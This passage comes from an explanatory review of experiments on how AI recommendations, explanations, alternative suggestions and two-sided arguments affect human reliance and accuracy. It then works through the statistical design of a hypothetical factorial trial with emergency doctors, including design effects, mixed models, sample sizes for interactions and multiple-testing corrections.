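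*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in a field experiment with a real selection task. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 health projects for a competition run by MIT Solve, which supports projects with a social purpose. The evaluators were 72 experts and 156 volunteers from MIT Solve's community, and they made 3,002 decisions in all. One group worked alone, another saw a recommendation to pass or reject each project, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The advice came from GPT-4, according to a seminar announcement by UMass.

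In Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), both groups with AI agreed with its recommendations roughly 75% of the time. Evaluators who never saw the recommendations matched them 54% of the time, so more than half of the apparent acceptance would have occurred without any advice. The two AI groups also differed in which recommendations they followed.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a later version of the research paper, in which recommendations improved the quality of decisions only when they came without rationales. The rationales made evaluators especially likely to follow advice to reject a project, and evaluators turned down substantially more projects that a panel of experts would have advanced. The researchers say that the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice, because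 people read the rationales instead of checking the project for themselves.

The rationales may have influenced rejections more because an argument against a new project is easy to write and hard to refute. Every early project has gaps in its evidence, and a fluent list of them sounds sensible even when the idea is good. Rejecting a project also feels safer, since nobody sees what it would have become. An evaluator looking for fraud, however, might make fewer costly mistakes if the same display made them quicker to reject.

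The experiment can't show which projects would have succeeded. An evaluator counts as wrong here for disagreeing with four experts, who can also misjudge unusual ideas. The evaluators also had to screen many projects quickly, which left little time for independent checks. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reported that people who engaged more closely with the AI's advice overrode it more often on objective criteria, especially when they could see the reasons for it. Evaluators can look up an objective criterion, such as whether a project has a working prototype, in the application, but they have no such quick check for whether an idea is promising.

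## Explaining several options or arguing both sides

A hospital might replace the single suggestion "clot in the lung" with "clot in the lung or heart attack" and give a reason for each. If doctors then made better diagnoses, the second option might have helped, or the reasons, or only the combination. Researchers need four displays to find out:

| | No reasons | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **One suggestion** | Clot | Clot, because blood oxygen is low |
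| **Two suggestions** | Clot or heart attack | Clot, because blood oxygen is low, or heart attack, because the pain spreads to the arm |

Comparing two displays in the same column isolates the effect of the number of suggestions, and comparing two in the same row isolates the effect of the explanation. The hospital changed both at once, so comparing its old and new displays isolates neither. Even in the right-hand column the comparison isn't perfectly clean, because a second suggestion also adds a second reason. Most experiments on explained alternatives leave out at least one of the four displays. Several also use displays that don't fit in the table, such as arguments for and against one answer.

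### Reasons for the runner-up

Bansal, Wu and colleagues reported one of the largest of these experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020, presented at a conference in 2021). The 1,626 participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 four-option law-school questions. About 100 people saw each display on each task. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the law-school task.

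The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone (84% on the reviews and 65% on the law-school questions). In most earlier experiments the AI had been much better than the people, so an explanation could raise accuracy just by making people follow the AI more often.

Every display with AI help recommended one answer and gave the model's confidence in it. The simplest display showed only these. A second also explained the recommended answer, by highlighting influential words in the review or, for the law-school questions, by giving one or two sentences written by a person. A third explained the model's second choice as well. A fourth, adaptive display explained the second choice only when the model's confidence was low.

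People who saw the AI's confidence but no explanation got 89% of the beer reviews right, compared with 82% for people without help and 84% for the AI alone. They were also more accurate than both on the other two tasks. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 88% when the display explained the top answer. Explaining two answers instead of one made no significant difference either, and people did no better with the adaptive display than with confidence alone.

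The overall scores hide two opposite effects. When the display explained only the top answer, people were more likely to accept the AI's correct suggestions. But when the AI was wrong on the beer reviews and law-school questions, they did worse than with confidence alone. Also explaining the second choice weakened both effects. On the book reviews, however, people who saw the top answer explained did 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less for those reviews because its mistakes were easy to spot.

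The adaptive display made people less likely to accept low-confidence suggestions than an explanation of the top answer did. But the AI was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set of 50. If people rejected each of those 25 suggestions 10 percentage points more often, they would catch 0.7 more errors but lose 1.8 right answers. To improve their overall accuracy, they would have to raise their rejection rate for wrong suggestions by more than two and a half times as much as for right ones. Few people seem to have used the explanations to tell the two apart. In a sample of written comments, only 17 people (5%) said they used them to check the AI's reasoning.

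Comparing confidence alone with an explained top answer isolates the effect of the explanation, but no comparison isolates the effect of the number of suggestions. Each review had only two possible answers, and the AI always recommended one, so explaining both added evidence for an option people already had in mind. On the law-school questions, explaining the second choice also singled it out from the other options, so the number of suggestions and the explanation changed together. A display that marked the top two answers without explaining them would have separated these effects.

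### When the alternative is always wrong

A *contrastive explanation* shows why one option is better than a named alternative, called the *foil*. A doctor who already suspects a heart attack may get little from a list of reasons for a clot, and more from an explanation of why a clot is more likely than a heart attack.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested contrastive explanations on 628 people. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Unaided people choose correctly about 30% of the time, and the simulated AI was right 71.4% of the time. A second model, trained on the public's answers, predicted what most people would choose, and the explanations contrasted the AI's choice with this prediction (the foil).

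One character, Natalie, is 62, retired, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates. The one-sided explanation lists everything that makes pilates suitable. In the contrastive explanation, many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

Some participants saw a random exercise as the foil. Others chose first and then saw an explanation that compared the AI's suggestion with their own choice. To measure learning, everyone also answered five questions without AI before the main task and five after it. The post-task scores below are adjusted for the pre-task scores.

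| Display | Wrong suggestions followed | Right answers afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the popular choice | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 59% | 43% |

People whose explanations contrasted the AI's suggestion with the popular choice learned significantly more than those given one-sided explanations, though the gain was less than half a question on a five-question test. The test came straight after the task, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted. Accuracy during the task was similar (56% and 58%), and none of the differences in over-reliance was significant.

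Buçinca and colleagues trace the lack of effect on over-reliance to their choice of foils. When the AI was right, the foil was the most popular wrong answer. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the most popular wrong answer, and the foil was the next most popular one. People who compared the two options then had only wrong answers to choose from, and they settled on the better one. Because the popular-choice foil was never correct, two options were no more likely than one to include the correct answer.

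An example with three options shows why such a design can't reveal the benefit of a good alternative. A patient is having a heart attack, the possible diagnoses are clot, heart attack and reflux, and the model wrongly suggests a clot. Of 100 doctors who see only that suggestion, 60 accept it. Suppose that when the display adds a foil (an alternative diagnosis), half of those 60 compare the two diagnoses carefully and choose the one that fits better.

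| Foil | What the 30 careful doctors choose | Doctors who accept the clot |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 |
| Reflux | Clot, which fits better than reflux | 60 |
| Heart attack | Heart attack | 30 |

The 30 doctors think equally hard whichever alternative they see, but only the second can lead them to the correct diagnosis. An experiment that used only reflux as the alternative would therefore show no benefit from offering alternatives.

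Weak foils probably don't explain the whole result. In the group that chose first, the foil was the participant's own answer. That answer was sometimes right when the AI was wrong (people without AI got 29% of these questions right), yet over-reliance in this group was no lower. The text always supported the AI's suggestion, so it could lead people to abandon a correct answer, and Buçinca and colleagues suspect that addressing someone's own choice made it more persuasive. A random foil would be right about one time in six when the AI was wrong. Over-reliance was slightly lower in the group given random foils, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

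Comparing one-sided with contrastive explanations can't separate the effect of the number of options from the effect of the explanation, because the contrastive text both names another option and gives different reasons. No participant saw the two exercises without reasons. Comparing the popular foil with the random one does isolate the effect of which alternative is named. Buçinca and colleagues cite the review and law-school experiment as evidence that showing an AI's top two predictions can reduce over-reliance, but that experiment varied the explanations.

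### Arguments for and against

A language model can also argue both sides and let the reader decide. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Eighty people, 16 for each of five displays, judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims, based on Wikipedia articles, to fool readers.

The one-sided explanation gave a verdict and an argument for it. The two-sided display showed one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false, with no overall verdict. The table shows people's accuracy separately for cases where the one-sided verdict was right and cases where it was wrong.

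| Display | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Compared with the one-sided explanation, arguing both sides raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points when the model's verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the verdict was right. Both changes were significant. They cancel out if the model is right 60% of the time, since 0.4 × 21 equals 0.6 × 14. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people would be more accurate overall with the one-sided explanation (roughly 75%, compared with 69% when both sides are argued).

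The two arguments were often hard to judge. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins. The argument for the claim also had him third, and the argument against it had him fifth, which is correct. A reader who doesn't know the answer can't tell from the two texts which number GPT-3.5 made up. People given Wikipedia passages did about as well as those shown both arguments, or somewhat better, but they took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for people given the one-sided explanation.

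GPT-3.5 sometimes helped people by failing to argue as instructed. When told to refute a true claim, it might agree that the claim was true. In about 27% of the written reasons that Si and colleagues analysed, people had noticed that both sides reached the same answer. This clue may be less common with newer models.

The two-sided display adds an argument for the other answer and also removes the verdict, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Without a verdict, people could no longer just copy it, and that alone might explain both the fall in over-reliance and the loss of right answers.

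In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) kept the AI's answer on the screen throughout. People who had finished high school judged answers to very hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and 25 people saw each display.

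| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer with arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer with arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Answer with the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

When people saw only arguments for the AI's answer, they accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Adding arguments against it lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 percentage points and of right answers by 6. The fact-checking experiment found an effect in the same direction, but it also removed the AI's verdict. Here the AI's answer stayed in place, so removing the verdict may not fully explain the fact-checking result. However, each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the differences have a margin of error of at least 13 points, and the researchers do not report significance tests for them.

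In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the model's full reasoning and people who saw arguments for both sides had the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, and both groups accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The groups differed in how willing they were to accept any answer, right or wrong. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

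Every display showed one suggested answer, so comparing "answer only" with "arguments for" isolates the effect of a one-sided explanation, and adding the arguments against isolates the effect of the objections. Neither comparison tests the number of suggestions. Half of the suggested answers were wrong, which also favours displays that make people sceptical. Two-sided arguments would lose their advantage over one-sided ones once the AI was right more than about 64% of the time.

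### Fitting the argument to the person's trust

Counter-arguments most help people who would otherwise accept a suggestion without thinking, but may mislead people who already doubt it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested a system that argues for its suggestion when the user's trust is low and raises doubts about it when trust is high.

Graduates answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an initial answer, saw a simulated AI's suggestion and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. There were 30 graduates or 20 doctors per display. The AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in an overconfident version that only the graduates saw.

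Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted their reliance on it. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when trust was higher.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the explanations. If trust was below 5, people saw a few sentences in support of the suggestion. If it was above 8, the system stood by its suggestion but added one or two reasons why it might be wrong. The researchers first tested the two kinds separately, on problems where the person and the AI initially disagreed:

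| When the system explained | Change in reliance | Gain in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Support when trust was low | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | 10–19% |
| Doubts when trust was high | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% | 8–20% |

Showing the same explanations on every problem helped less, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. Using both kinds in one session gave better results than either alone. The approach also worked with a real but small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. When trust was very low or very high, final accuracy on disagreements was 67.8% with adapted explanations and 58.4% without them.

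The researchers randomly assigned which display people saw, but not how much they trusted the AI. An explanation can change how much people trust the AI afterwards, and therefore which people and problems count as "low trust" later in the session. Some of the improvement when trust was low may therefore come from comparing different people. Some may also come from people slowing down. A forced ten-second pause with no explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high, and people who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer.

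Outside a laboratory, few people would rate their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate it from the record of earlier problems, but their best estimates correlated only moderately with people's own ratings (about 0.5). The experiment also revealed the right answer immediately, which most workplaces don't do. High trust is sometimes justified, and raising doubts could then do harm.

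People saw a single suggestion in every condition. Comparing no explanations with constant explanations isolates the effect of the explanation, except that explanations also add a wait. The effect of when people see explanations comes from comparing constant with adapted ones.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed dropping the recommendation altogether. In Miller's *evaluative AI*, the person considers possible answers and the system gives evidence for and against each. The emergency doctor could ask for the evidence for and against a clot, then a heart attack, without learning which diagnosis the model rates as more likely.

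One way to produce such evidence is to calculate the *weight of evidence*, which measures how much a finding favours a diagnosis:

weight = ln [P(finding if the diagnosis is right) ÷ P(finding if it is wrong)]

Suppose 60% of patients with a clot have low blood oxygen, and 20% of those without one do. Low blood oxygen then has a weight of ln 3, or +1.10. If 30% of patients with a clot have a normal heart rate, and 60% of those without one do, a normal heart rate has a weight of ln 0.5, or −0.69. For a patient with both findings, the total is +0.41, which multiplies the odds of a clot by 1.5 if the findings are independent within each group.

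A positive total does not mean that a clot is likely. If one in ten such patients has a clot, the total raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:6, a probability of 14%. Doctors who treated the total as a recommendation would be wrong for most of these patients, so they also need to know how common the condition is. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that applies this method to skin images, showing the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis.

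*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared evidence of this kind with two other displays, one with a recommendation and one with only the AI's explanation. With the evidence, people made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than with either alternative, though under-reliance was slightly higher than with the recommendation. The evidence and recommendation displays differ in the reasons they give, the options those reasons cover and whether the system takes a side, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference.

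The results were less favourable in Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, where exploring evidence without a recommendation took longer and did not improve accuracy. But the people who did this improved most between the practice and test rounds at telling real themes from false ones. Like the exercise experiment, this suggests that people may learn more when a display makes them compare options, even if their immediate decisions are no better.

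The main practical objection is the extra time. If each decision took 20 seconds longer, as in the word puzzles, someone making 200 decisions a day would need more than an extra hour. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) says that evaluative AI also takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. According to the paper, the effort is worthwhile when the stakes are high and the person has time to explore the options. Emergency doctors often make high-stakes decisions without that time. Miller accepts that recommendations may work best for some purposes, such as making decisions at scale.

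### The display that experiments leave out

None of the five experiments below includes several suggestions without reasons.

| Experiment | One suggestion, no reasons | Several, no reasons | One, with reasons | Several, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Partly: reasons for two answers, one recommended |
| Buçinca and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Partly: the foil is there to be rejected |
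| Si and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Partly: both answers argued, none recommended |
| Palod and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues also did not test lists without explanations, because each of its five listed diagnoses came with a justification. The experiments on conformal sets tested only lists without explanations. Combining the two groups of studies can't replace a direct comparison, since they also differ in tasks, models and participants.

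Two searches of a preprint archive found no experiment that clearly tests all four displays, although medical or psychology journals may contain one. Such an experiment would need many more participants than a simple comparison. The closest candidate is *What can AI do for me* (2018), in which Shi Feng and Jordan Boyd-Graber studied Quizbowl, a trivia game where each new word of a question is a further clue. They compared several kinds of computer help, including a list of the computer's guesses and highlighted words that linked the question to its evidence. The list changes the number of suggestions, and the highlighting is an explanation, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of one from the other. Comparing the list with and without highlighting would isolate the effect of the explanation.

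## Designing a fair comparison

An experiment could fill this gap by comparing five groups of emergency doctors. Four groups would see either one suggested diagnosis or three, with or without explanations, and the fifth would work without the model. In the version developed here, researchers assign doctors to groups at random. Each doctor uses written notes to diagnose 20 patients drawn at random from the same pool of 100. The accuracy figures are invented.

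| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **One suggestion** | 68% | 70% |
| **Three suggestions** | 70% | 76% |

Doctors without the model are right 60% of the time, and the model's first suggestion is right for 75 of the 100 patients.

### What each comparison estimates

Statisticians call this four-group grid a 2×2 *factorial design*. A *main effect* is the average effect of one change across both versions of the other. An *interaction* is how much the effect of one change depends on the other.

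| Comparison | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation, with one suggestion | 70 − 68 | 2 |
| Explanation, with three suggestions | 76 − 70 | 6 |
| Main effect of the explanation | (2 + 6) ÷ 2 | 4 |
| Main effect of the longer list | (2 + 6) ÷ 2 | 4 |
| Interaction | 6 − 2 | 4 |
| Both changes at once | 76 − 68 | 8 |

A hospital that replaced one suggestion without an explanation with several suggestions with explanations would gain 8 points. Showing several suggestions would add 2 points alone, as would adding an explanation, so the other 4 points come from combining them.

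Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, describe two traditions of factorial design. In one, researchers assume that two treatments do not interact, so they can use every participant to estimate both effects. The ISIS-2 trial tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase this way in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. The other tradition began with farm experiments, and its founders valued the design because it could reveal interactions. This second tradition suits this experiment better, since nobody knows whether explanations work the same way for one suggestion as for three. The 4-point average would overstate the benefit for a hospital that displays one suggestion and understate it for a hospital that displays three.

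The unaided group shows whether each display is better than no help, but it does not fit into the grid. Lu and colleagues had the same problem in their second experiment, which crossed two features of a second opinion and added a control group. They compared each of the other four groups with the control group, then analysed those four as a grid.

The model's own accuracy is a tougher standard. Doctors did better with any of the four displays than without help, but only those who saw the explained list did better than the policy of always taking the model's first suggestion, and only by a point. Without this benchmark, a reader might think the other three displays helped doctors and the model work well together, when the doctors were less accurate than the model alone. Researchers should measure the model's accuracy on the cases that people judge, because it can differ from the model's usual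 performance. Lu's model was right on 77.6% of its test reviews but 75% of the 20 in the experiment.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) used the AI's accuracy on its own as a benchmark in three experiments where people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI alone was right 92.5% of the time. People did better than that with only one of the displays, reaching 93.2%, a difference that Kokje and colleagues call marginal.

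### What else changes with the length of the list

The single suggestion should be the first entry on the list that the other group sees. Researchers can ensure this by generating each list once and hiding the lower entries from the single-suggestion group. If they prompt a language model separately for one diagnosis and for several, its top diagnosis may change, as happened in the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues.

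A list of three suggestions differs from a single suggestion in at least five ways, even when the first entry is the same. A study could control for each one, but every control has a drawback.

| What changes | Control | Cost of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the right diagnosis is on the screen more often | Compare the displays on patients for whom both include it or both omit it | It leaves out the patients for whom a list could help most |
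| Confidence information: the order or probabilities show how close the alternatives are | Give the first suggestion's probability in every group and no other probabilities | Doctors lose information that a real list might give |
| Reading time | Set the same minimum time per patient in every group | A forced wait may itself make people think |
| Position on the screen | Shuffle the entries and label the model's first choice | Few real tools work this way |
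| Amount of explanation | Give one and three suggestions the same total number of words | Each of the three gets a thinner explanation |

Equal coverage needs the most care. Cresswell and colleagues could match it between two kinds of list, but one suggestion and three from the same model will almost never have equal coverage over all patients. Researchers can instead divide patients into three groups: those for whom the first suggestion is right, those for whom the right diagnosis is lower on the list, and those for whom it is missing. In the first and third groups, a longer list adds only wrong diagnoses, so any difference between the displays comes from seeing more options. Results for the second group show how much doctors gain from the extra right answers.

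The amount of explanation is also hard to equalise. If the model writes 40 words about each diagnosis, doctors with three suggestions read 120 words and doctors with one read 40. Cutting the three explanations to about 13 words each would equalise the totals, but might remove the detail doctors need to check the diagnoses. Padding the single explanation to 120 words might make its best point harder to find. The safest approach is to split the group that gets one explained suggestion, showing half the 40-word explanation and half the 120-word one. If the two halves perform alike, length is unlikely to explain the difference between them and the doctors with three suggestions.

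Researchers can show the groups without explanations filler text of the same length, such as a description of how the hospital records its notes. If doctors do as well with filler as with explanations, the extra reading or the pause may account for the benefit. The filler must not hint at the diagnosis or the quality of the model. Some doctors will learn to skip it, so researchers should also record how long each screen stays open.

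Researchers can also create a confound by adding two features at once, as Benk and Miller did when they combined explanations with signs of uncertainty. In the doctors' experiment, the explanations should not include the model's confidence unless every other display does too.

### Choosing the AI's mistakes

Researchers can use a model's natural mistakes or plant their own. Natural mistakes are realistic, but they tend to fall on hard cases, so people may do worse on them even without bad advice. Planted mistakes can appear on any case. In *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*, Cao (2026) registered a plan to give about 600 people up to eight reasoning tasks each, with the computer assigning right or wrong advice for each one. If some people see right advice and others see wrong advice on the same task, the task's difficulty cannot explain the difference between the two groups.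 However, planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than a real model's.

Accurate models make too few mistakes for researchers to study over-reliance easily. Each block of 40 photograph pairs in Kokje's experiments contained only three wrong predictions, which the researchers repeatedly say may have been too few to detect differences. Lu and colleagues avoided training a very accurate model so that they would have enough errors to analyse.

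A high error rate can distort the results because people adjust to it. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Carragher and Hancock in which people relied more on a face-matching system when it was more accurate, even though nobody had told them how accurate it was. Researchers can measure doctors' accuracy separately for right and wrong suggestions and reweight the results to a realistic error rate, but this assumes that doctors would be equally alert if errors were rarer. A small extra group with a realistic error rate would test that assumption.

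For lists, researchers must also decide whether the right diagnosis stays on the list when the first suggestion is wrong. This choice can determine the result in advance. In the invented experiment, the first suggestion is right for 75 patients. Doctors with one suggestion get 64 of these right, and doctors with three get 62. For the other 25 patients, doctors with one suggestion get 4 right (16%). Doctors with three choose the right diagnosis 52% of the time when it is on the list, and think of it themselves 12% of the time when it is not.

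| When the first suggestion is wrong, the right diagnosis is | Right with one suggestion | Right with three suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the list | 64 + 4 = 68 | 62 + 13 = 75 |
| On the list half the time | 64 + 4 = 68 | 62 + 8 = 70 |
| Never on the list | 64 + 4 = 68 | 62 + 3 = 65 |

The doctors behave identically in all three rows, but the list is 7 points ahead in the first and 3 points behind in the last. A researcher who plants errors by swapping the top two entries would get the result in the first row, while one who replaces the right diagnosis with a wrong one would get the result in the last. The weak foils in the experiment on contrastive explanations had an effect similar to the one in the last row.

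The fairest comparison uses the model's own lists, so that the right diagnosis appears as often as it would in practice. If researchers plant errors instead, they should still include the right diagnosis that often. Reporting results separately for the three types of patient also lets a hospital with a different model estimate its own results.

### People, cases and decisions

Twenty decisions by one doctor contain less information than single decisions by 20 doctors, because a doctor who trusts the model with one patient will probably trust it with the next. The *within-person correlation*, ρ, measures how similar two decisions by the same person tend to be. When each person makes m decisions and sees only one display, researchers divide the total number of decisions by the *design effect* to find how many independent decisions would carry the same information:

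design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In Lu's first experiment, 428 people judged 20 reviews each, making 8,560 decisions. With a within-person correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so these decisions provide as much information as about 2,950 independent ones.

Lu and colleagues tested whether reliance on the model differed between the four groups and reported F(3, 8556) = 28.31, where F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The 3 is the number of groups minus one, and 8556 is the number of decisions minus the number of groups, so the test treated every decision as independent. If the test had used one average per person, the second number would have been 424.

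Dividing F by the design effect gives a rough correction. For overall reliance, F falls from 28.31 to 9.8, which is still very unlikely to be due to chance. For accuracy in the second experiment, F falls from 3.33 (p = 0.010) to about 1.1, a value that would be exceeded by chance about a third of the time. Any within-person correlation above about 0.02 would make the accuracy result non-significant, so the falls in accuracy in two of the groups may well be due to chance.

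A correlation of 0.1 is plausible, but the correlation varies between tasks. In Kokje's experiments, lasting differences between people accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation, measured on the log-odds scale. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planned for a design effect of 1.25 in *Bias in the Loop*, the data-labelling experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe. With ten decisions per person, that implies a correlation of about 0.03.

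Collecting more decisions from each person soon adds little information. If one person's decisions have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, 20 of them are worth 6.9 independent decisions, 50 are worth 8.5, and no number is worth more than 10. Researchers usually gain more by recruiting more people.

The cases in an experiment are a sample, just as the participants are. Everyone in Lu's first experiment saw the same five wrong suggestions, so the finding about over-reliance rests on five reviews. Suppose the effect of a second opinion varied from review to review with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average over five reviews would then estimate the effect on reviews in general with a standard error of about 4.5 points, however many people took part. This is why the doctors' experiment uses 100 patients instead of the same 20 for everyone.

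A *mixed model* takes account of both people and cases. For the four groups in the grid, it could be:

log-odds of a right diagnosis = b₀ + b₁L + b₂E + b₃(L × E) + doctor + patient

L is −½ for one suggestion and +½ for three, and E is −½ without an explanation and +½ with one. With this coding, the main effects are b₁ and b₂, and the interaction is b₃. The "doctor" term is higher for more skilful doctors, and the "patient" term is higher for easier patients. Both terms are *random effects*: the model treats these doctors and patients as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. Kokje and colleagues used random effects for people and photograph pairs in their main analyses, and Lu and colleagues used them for people and reviews in exploratory analyses. The doctors' experiment should also let the effect of each display vary from patient to patient, because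 otherwise the effects in a few unusual patients could be mistaken for a general effect.

The coding changes what the coefficients mean. If L and E were coded 0 and 1 instead of −½ and +½, b₂ would be the effect of an explanation when only one suggestion is shown, and a researcher could easily misreport it as the average effect.

An interaction can also appear in percentage points but not in log-odds, or the reverse. For example, multiplying the odds of a right answer by 1.5 raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, but only from 90% to 93%. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the data.

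### Why interactions need so many people

Suppose that N doctors are divided equally among the four groups, and that their individual scores have a standard deviation of σ. A main effect compares one half of the doctors with the other, so its standard error is

√[σ² ÷ (N/2) + σ² ÷ (N/2)] = 2σ ÷ √N

The interaction is a difference between two differences, so it combines the uncertainty of four averages, each from a quarter of the doctors:

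√[4 × σ² ÷ (N/4)] = 4σ ÷ √N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many people. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains this in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The 16 in the title applies to an interaction half as large as the main effect, which Gelman considers a more reasonable expectation.

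Walwyn and colleagues show that a factorial trial estimates main effects and interactions with equal precision. This is consistent with the point above because they use an older definition by the statistician Frank Yates, in which the interaction is half the difference between the two effects. Halving the difference also halves its standard error. In the doctors' experiment, Yates's interaction would be 2 points instead of 4, with the same standard error as the main effect. The experiment would still need four times as many doctors, because the effect would be half as large relative to its standard error.

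With accuracy of about 70%, 20 patients per doctor and a within-person correlation of 0.1, doctors' scores would have a standard deviation of about 17 points. The study would then need about 600 doctors across the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point main effect, and about 2,400 to have the same chance with a 4-point interaction. With only 600 doctors, the chance of detecting the interaction would be about 29%. If the true interaction were 2 points, the chance would be 10%, and Gelman's simulation shows that statistically significant estimates would be more than three times too large on average.

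Data Colada, a research methods blog, gives a similar warning about follow-up studies. If 100 people are enough to test an effect with two groups, a 2×2 experiment needs 800 to show that a second factor reduces the effect by 70%. It also criticises the common shortcut of inferring an interaction because one effect is significant and the other is not. In the doctors' experiment, explanations might significantly improve accuracy with three suggestions but not with one. The researchers would still have to test the difference between the two effects to show that they differed.

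Few researchers could recruit 2,400 emergency doctors. A study needs far fewer if every doctor uses all four displays, because differences in skill between doctors then largely cancel out. If each doctor saw 20 patients with each display, about 46 doctors would be enough for the main effects and about 185 for the interaction, assuming that the displays affect all doctors similarly. However, a doctor who has just used lists might keep thinking of alternatives after switching to single suggestions. Varying the order of the displays spreads this effect evenly across them but doesn't remove it. Each doctor would also have to see 80 patients, which makes for a long session.

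### Fixing the plan in advance

In a *preregistration*, researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data. The preregistration for the doctors' experiment should name accuracy as the main outcome and specify the comparisons, the number of doctors and the rules for excluding any of them.

A preregistration helps readers distinguish predictions from patterns researchers noticed afterwards. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to withhold an answer. They tested for this interaction in three experiments and found it in none. Two of the experiments did show an interaction for accuracy, but the preregistration lets readers see that this result was exploratory.

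Preregistrations are often incomplete. For example, the public record of Cao's trial does not state the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect. If the trial finds no difference, readers will have to work out whether its sample was large enough to detect one.

Testing several outcomes increases the chance of a false positive. Researchers who run 15 independent tests at the 5% level (five outcomes in each of three comparisons) have a 54% chance of at least one significant result even if no real differences exist. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), a study of AI in advising and medicine, groups related outcomes into families in advance and applies two corrections within each family. The main one, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, limits the expected share of significant results that are false positives. The stricter check,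 Holm's method, limits the chance of any false positive.

Suppose the doctors' experiment gives p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.30 for five outcomes. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 5, the next with 0.05 ÷ 4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold, so two results count as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the five values with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and counts every result up to the largest p-value that meets its threshold, so four are significant. A researcher who picked the method after seeing these values could report either two findings or four.

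### Timing and the length of the task

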